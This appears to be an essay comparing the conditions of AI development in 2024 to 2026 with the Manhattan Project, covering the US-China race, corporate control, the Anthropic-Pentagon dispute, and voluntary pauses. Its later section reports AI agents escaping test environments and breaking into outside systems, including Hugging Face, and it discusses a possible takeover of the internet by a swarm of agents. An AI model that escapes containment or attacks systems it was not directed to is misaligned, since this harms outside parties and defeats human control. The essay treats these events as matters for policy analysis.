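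### Copies, chips and gradual gains

The second objection is that AI is diffuse. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. In 2024, models only one generation behind the best were often free to download, and users could cheaply remove their safeguards.

Treaties are much harder to make work when a technology is widespread, but the effect on the conditions in which it arrives is more mixed. In August 1945 only one country had the bomb, and no other could retaliate with one. Such a monopoly is unlikely when the technology is widespread. But every developer can then name several rivals, so a perceived race is easy to believe in and hard to end. If the conditions turn out to be bad, a small group of governments will also find it difficult to improve them.

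The most advanced AI was less diffuse. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Horowitz and Kahn accept that one Taiwanese company dominated the manufacture of the most advanced chips and relied on machines from one Dutch company, but they expect this to be temporary. Smugglers were already getting chips into China. For at least a few years, the most capable systems depended on two rival powers, an uncomfortable parallel with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union held most nuclear weapons.

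Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the advantage from AI grows gradually. They overstate the contrast, since American planners in 1947 did not think their small stock of bombs could decide a war. But they are right that AI has no obvious equivalent of the first test in New Mexico. It will emerge over many years, during which people can notice and correct mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might give its creator a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The belief that such a breakthrough is near could start a race even if the belief is wrong.

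### Companies in place of armies

The remaining objection to the comparison is that private companies lead AI, whereas governments controlled the bomb. A company has no enemy city to attack, so one of the worst conditions of 1945 is absent. Its scientists can usually resign and explain why, but Joseph Rotblat had to keep his reasons secret when he left the Manhattan Project. Its customers can also discover faults that a secret military project would hide.

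Companies have their own reasons to hurry. Their investors expect a return, much as James Byrnes expected Congress to ask what it had got for the two billion dollars spent on the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn note that companies need to release their models widely to earn a profit. Klyman and Piliero think that record investment gives companies strong incentives to look for loopholes in government controls, and cite Nvidia's repeated circumvention of American restrictions on chip exports. Companies are therefore likely to release models early to a great many people, which is a different danger from a planned attack.

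Commercial rivalry can also add to lock-in without a war, as it did when General Electric and Westinghouse sold light water plants at a loss. AI companies that compete on price and speed might settle on a design for similar reasons, and that design may not be the safest.

Private leadership of AI may not last, either. The contrast with the bomb is sharpest if one compares AI in 2024 with fission in 1945. But in 1939 universities and private backers were paying for most fission research in the United States, and by 1942 the Army was in charge.

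## 2024 to 2026: the conditions in which advanced AI is arriving

By December 2026, no army had taken over AI the way the US Army took over fission research in 1942. The United States was not at war with China, its main rival in AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that November, for the third time that year according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

The biggest improvement on the conditions of 1945 is that no great powers are at war with each other. That may not last, since Europe was also at peace when physicists announced the discovery of fission in January 1939. A war between the United States and China could well be about Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Such a war would make both armed forces want AI more while cutting off much of the hardware it runs on.

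Meanwhile, smaller wars are going on. *Where is capitalism heading?*, an article by Choonara published in a Marxist journal in mid-2026, mentions Sudan, Yemen and a clash between Iran and the United States and its allies.

### The fear of China

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Gibbons quotes this recommendation and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The administration now calls AI in general "superintelligence", or SI.

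The Allies captured papers from Heisenberg's colleagues and learned from them how little he had achieved. China's progress in AI is much easier to follow, because anyone can download and test many of its models. It is harder to tell whether the Chinese government is hurrying towards superintelligence or mostly wants useful products, so the race could still be partly imaginary. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warned today's experts that they could repeat the mistake of the generation that raced against Germany.

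Trump also says that the United States is leading "by a lot". If he is right, the country has time to be careful, but his officials conclude that it must keep going. Similarly, the Manhattan Project did not slow down when reports from Germany showed that nobody was close behind.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued more convincingly for speed. He says the United States needs the best models to defend itself against attacks that use Chinese ones. He weakened this argument by adding that any AI attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", although OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July. He may have meant only attacks that someone had ordered.

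Unlike the refugees who warned about a German bomb, companies have a commercial interest in this fear. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2017, when the Chinese government announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon began citing China to head off regulation, and Transformer gives Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony as an early example. The companies may still be right about China, but their interest is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

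Some people in the industry oppose a crash programme. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project style super intelligent AI race* reports that Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and two AI executives warned that racing for superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive Chinese strike. Their warning appeared in the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This danger is new, because Germany could not have bombed Los Alamos, whereas data centres are large, easy to find and open to sabotage over the internet.

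The companies also fear each other. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on Google DeepMind, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that OpenAI's founders wanted to be safer than DeepMind, and that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Each group added a competitor to the race because it distrusted the people already in it, and Frisch and Peierls had wanted a British bomb for much the same reason.

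### Who pays and who decides

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that AI's main actors, investment and intellectual property are all in the private sector. He cites an estimate, which he admits is very uncertain, that AI is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

An October 2026 article in Mint calls the two projects "polar opposites" because the government started and ran the bomb project. This is right, but the article goes too far in claiming that the government understood exactly what it was doing, since in 1946 Truman did not know how many bombs he had.

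Gibbons thinks private control is worse in one respect, because the heads of AI companies answer to investors, while voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order to launch nuclear weapons. She notes that one of these company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published an essay in June 2026 asking the government to stop the deployment of risky models.

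The contrast is fair for today's presidents but less so for 1945. Americans had elected Truman as vice-president without knowing about the bomb. Few members of Congress knew about it either, so impeachment was hardly a safeguard. An AI company's customers and critics can at least see what it has released, but the company can release a model without anyone else's agreement, and the harm may fall on people who never bought anything from it.

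Private control may also be temporary. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that governments ignored Szilard until most physicists agreed that a bomb was near, and then took over. He expected the same with AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* finds his premises about growth in spending and computing power believable but denies that a state takeover follows from them.

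So far the sceptical reply looks better. By late 2026 many leading scientists believed that superintelligence was near, and Trump still preferred to leave the companies in charge. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". One reason may be that the government can buy much of what it wants, an option it did not have in 1942, when no company was selling atomic bombs.

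### What the armed forces want

Armies already use AI in war, though public information about this is patchy. +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources said officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Ukraine has used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight, when jamming has cut off the pilot.

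These are specialised tools. The best-documented dispute over a general model is between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

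The negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, barred Anthropic from his department's supply chain under two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the government's evidence. Researchers at one agency had found that Claude would not answer some of their questions, and the company had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The department worried that soldiers could die if a model refused to co-operate during an operation.

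This is a reasonable worry about a weapon, and Anthropic's worry about a weapon that selects its own targets was equally reasonable. The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California rejected one, finding that the government was unlawfully punishing Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this court saw no connection between the designation and the company's public statements, and thought the cause was the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

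The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Gibbons wrote on 29 September that the courts had found the department's action unlawful, but by then that was true of only one designation. In mid-November Anthropic was still challenging the ruling against it.

The Franck Report also asked the government to accept limits on how it used a technology, but the scientists who wrote it had no way to insist because the Army owned the bomb. Anthropic owned its models and could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms. It lost the contract by refusing, and the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers. A company can therefore withhold its own product, but it can't stop the military from using AI. Demand is also growing. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and AI.

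### Talks with China and limits on use

Niels Bohr's appeal for early talks with Stalin failed in 1944, but the American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in late September 2026, which would meet by November. The plan includes a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models.

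After the meeting he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The promise is also very loose. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes more general wording from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi asks the two countries to keep AI "under human control". Nobody has said which actions are major, and even an officer who approves a machine's target after twenty seconds is taking part in the decision. The wording of such promises matters, as it did when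 German officials defended the gas attack at Ypres.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders would come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He thinks the Chinese army wants AI mainly to decide faster than its enemies. If he is right, each side has a reason to keep the human part of the decision as short as possible.

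EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation at Shenzhen while Xi asked for co-ordination on safety. In 1946, by contrast, the United States proposed a powerful international authority over atomic energy.

### Secrecy, dissent and the builders' motives

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and, unlike Joseph Rotblat in 1944, could give his reasons in public. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of its reputation for caring about safety, but concluded that neither company was acting responsibly. Philbrick (2026) quotes him accusing them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

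Several people who stayed in the field publicly agreed with him. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence at about 50 per cent. A division head at Los Alamos would probably not have given a newspaper his estimate of the danger.

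Companies do keep secrets, including how they train their models. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares. The company dropped the practice after the report. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they know little about models still in development. For the most dangerous questions, the public therefore depends on what insiders choose to say, though insiders can now speak without going to prison, unlike in 1944.

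Their warnings raise the question that Thompson (2026) lists first in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*: why do people build something that they think might destroy the world? Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the physicists' reasons. These included the beliefs that scientific discoveries are inevitable and that the enemy would build the weapon anyway. James Chadwick, who later led the British team on the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country would build the bomb, and took sleeping pills every night for the next 28 years.

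Tallarita also gives two less familiar reasons. Governments treat the most powerful technology as a mark of national standing, so they want it even when it adds little to their security. And people who accept a danger in theory may not really believe in it. Tallarita admits that he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 without meaningfully changing his life. Coxon says something similar about his former colleagues.

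Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it. His method favours that answer, because a book about the making of the bomb is mostly about people who agreed to make it. But Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission, refused an invitation to join the British team. Even if a technology is inevitable, its timing and first owner may not be. Chadwick was right that somebody would build a bomb, but in 1941 it was still undecided when that would happen and who would have it first, and both mattered a great deal in August 1945.

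### Whether scientists in 1944 could have done the same

An open letter in July 2026 called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present*, reports that more than a thousand insiders from the leading companies had signed it by August, including Amodei. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

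Some companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August. In late September the Associated Press reported a second pause, covering the company's latest models, and OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce those promises.

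Almost none of this was possible in 1944. A public letter would have broken the secrecy laws, and even Szilard's private petition of July 1945 never reached the president. Groves set the schedule, so the scientists could not pause the work. They also had no safe way to reach their rivals. Werner Heisenberg visited Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941, but their accounts of the conversation differed so much that historians still argue about what Heisenberg wanted.

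The Manhattan Project physicists had an advantage that AI researchers lack, because theirs was the only project and it depended on a fairly small number of people who would have been almost impossible to replace in wartime. If most of the senior staff at Los Alamos had refused to continue in December 1944, the bomb would probably not have been ready before the war ended. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. Another Common Dreams article stresses that wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent. Both are right, because the scientists had influence but secrecy kept them from finding out how many of them would have refused.

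AI researchers can organise freely, but a strike at one company doesn't stop the others. Garton Ash compares the situation to ten separate Manhattan Projects run by competing corporations. If ten companies each had an 80 per cent chance of stopping after a serious warning, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would stop would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. These figures are invented, and companies don't decide independently, as Altman's promise shows. Matching promises raise the chance that everyone stops, but a single company that carries on gives all the others a reason to start again.

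The steps taken in 2026 also fall well short of what their supporters wanted. The companies chose their own pauses and can end them at any time. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of Schmidt's two co-authors, wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" for humanity to stay in control. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, responded by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Congress had passed no such law by then.

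### The cost of stopping

Tooze argues that the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is AI's ties to financial markets. Winding the project down would not have caused a crash, but AI now depends on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He repeats an Argentine commentator's claim that stopping the bomb in 1942 would have had no noticeable effect on the American economy, while stopping the AI boom in 2026 would make it collapse.

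There is good evidence for the size of the commitment. Tooze's *AI in the bond market* cites a forecast by the investment company Apollo that by 2030, firms building huge data centres will be five of the ten largest borrowers in the American investment-grade corporate bond market. Investment-grade bonds are the safer kind, held by pension funds and insurers, so this evidence fits badly with the phrase about junk bonds. But it strengthens his point, because cautious savers would share the losses. Trump's remark about trillions of dollars suggests that the government is thinking about the cost too.

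The bomb also became harder to stop as spending grew and officials began to fear a congressional investigation, so the comparison with 1942 is a little unfair. But those officials were worried about a few careers, while today the fear of financial loss extends to anyone with a pension.

Tooze's argument is strongest against an abrupt halt to the whole AI industry. Most proposals would pause only the training or release of the most advanced models, so companies could keep selling the ones they already have. OpenAI's pauses did not cause an economic collapse. A long pause would be harder for the economy to absorb because lenders are counting on rapid growth, and companies with large debts would be under pressure to break the pause.

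High spending does not guarantee that development will continue, either. Garton Ash points out that if superintelligence does not arrive soon, investors who have bet on it could themselves cause a crash. The conditions that make AI development hard to stop deliberately could therefore end up halting much of it anyway. A slowdown caused by a lack of money would give nobody a reason to spend more on safety.

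### The conditions side by side

| Condition | 1939 to 1945 | 2024 to 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between great powers | World war from September 1939 | None; several regional wars | Different |
| Feared rival | Germany, which had no serious bomb project | China, which has strong models but is behind by American accounts | Similar |
| Who pays and who decides | Governments | Mostly companies, with little legal control | Different |
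| Secrecy | Almost total | Partial; insiders can speak | Different |
| Military demand | The only customer | One customer among many, but willing to punish a supplier | Unclear |
| Norms on use | Allied acceptance of bombing cities | An unwritten understanding about human control | Unclear |
| Cost of stopping | Careers, and the fear of losing a war | Large losses for investors and savers | Different |
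| Public knowledge and dissent | Almost none before Hiroshima | Open letters, resignations and talk of new laws | Different |

Most of the differences favour AI, apart from the losses that stopping would cause and perhaps private control. But the conditions are not equally important. World war, secrecy and the acceptance of civilian deaths did most to turn a new discovery into an attack on two cities. AI is not arriving during a world war, and its development is only partly secret. Fear of a rival, the clearest similarity, was enough by itself to produce the hydrogen bomb.

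The present therefore looks more like 1949, when Truman's advisers were free to object to the hydrogen bomb, than like 1944. Those advisers made little difference, so today's open debate is only limited reassurance. The present is less alarming than 1949 in one respect, because most people who use advanced AI want it for everyday tasks such as writing a letter or fixing a program, while the hydrogen bomb had no everyday use.

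### Systems that act without permission

All of these conditions concern what people decide to do. Criminals and governments can misuse AI. In October 2026 the technology writer Azeem Azhar said that AI models could now find many flaws in software quickly and combine them in ways that human hackers would not (Krugman, 2026, *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*). He compared the moment to the start of the Covid pandemic in Wuhan. Somebody still has to direct such an attack, so it fits the definition of misuse, and governments can respond to it as they do to other crimes.

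The summer's incidents were different because AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and broke into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack. Nuclear history has accidents, such as the bombs that fell on North Carolina, but no close parallel to this, because a bomb cannot search for a way around its safeguards. Gibbons concludes that "surety", the Pentagon's word for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control, is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. Unlike armies, which lock their warheads away, AI companies earn money by distributing their models as widely as they can.

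People disagree about how far the danger extends. Amodei's essay raises the possibility that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* replies that AI researchers should copy the physicists who checked in 1942 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

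That standard is sensible but harder to meet for AI. The physicists had equations for how atmospheric nuclei react and lose heat, but nobody has equations for what a swarm of agents will do. The best evidence comes from experiments and accidents. The summer's incidents are good evidence that agents will sometimes break out to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they could keep control of a large part of the internet while people tried to remove them. It is also unclear who should bear the burden of proof if researchers cannot do the calculation, though in 1942 nobody would have accepted a test just because no one had proved that it would ignite the atmosphere.

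The argument from conditions applies only indirectly to AI systems that act without permission. This could happen even in a peaceful world run by careful governments, if nobody knew how to prevent it. Bad conditions would make it more likely, because companies in a hurry do less testing and are slower to withdraw a product. Good conditions would give researchers more time to solve the problem, but they might still fail.

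### Whether a disaster would bring cooperation

A paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that it will take a major crisis to bring about global co-ordination on AI. Garton Ash, who cites the paper, thinks even this is too optimistic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and four countries have built nuclear weapons outside it. An AI disaster would also hurt some countries and companies much more than others, and he sees no obvious equivalent of mutual assured destruction to restrain the United States and China.

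The record after 1945 partly supports him. Hiroshima made it possible to propose the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed within months, and the arms race followed. Everyone knew who had bombed Hiroshima, but governments would probably find it harder to agree on what had happened in an AI disaster. After a large cyberattack, they might argue for a year about whether a criminal, a rival state or a runaway system was responsible.

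But twenty-five years is misleading, because it counts only the most ambitious kind of agreement. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962. By the following June, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications line between their capitals, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They were still enemies, and the crisis had stopped short of disaster. The incident channel that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 is a similar kind of measure, and it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face.
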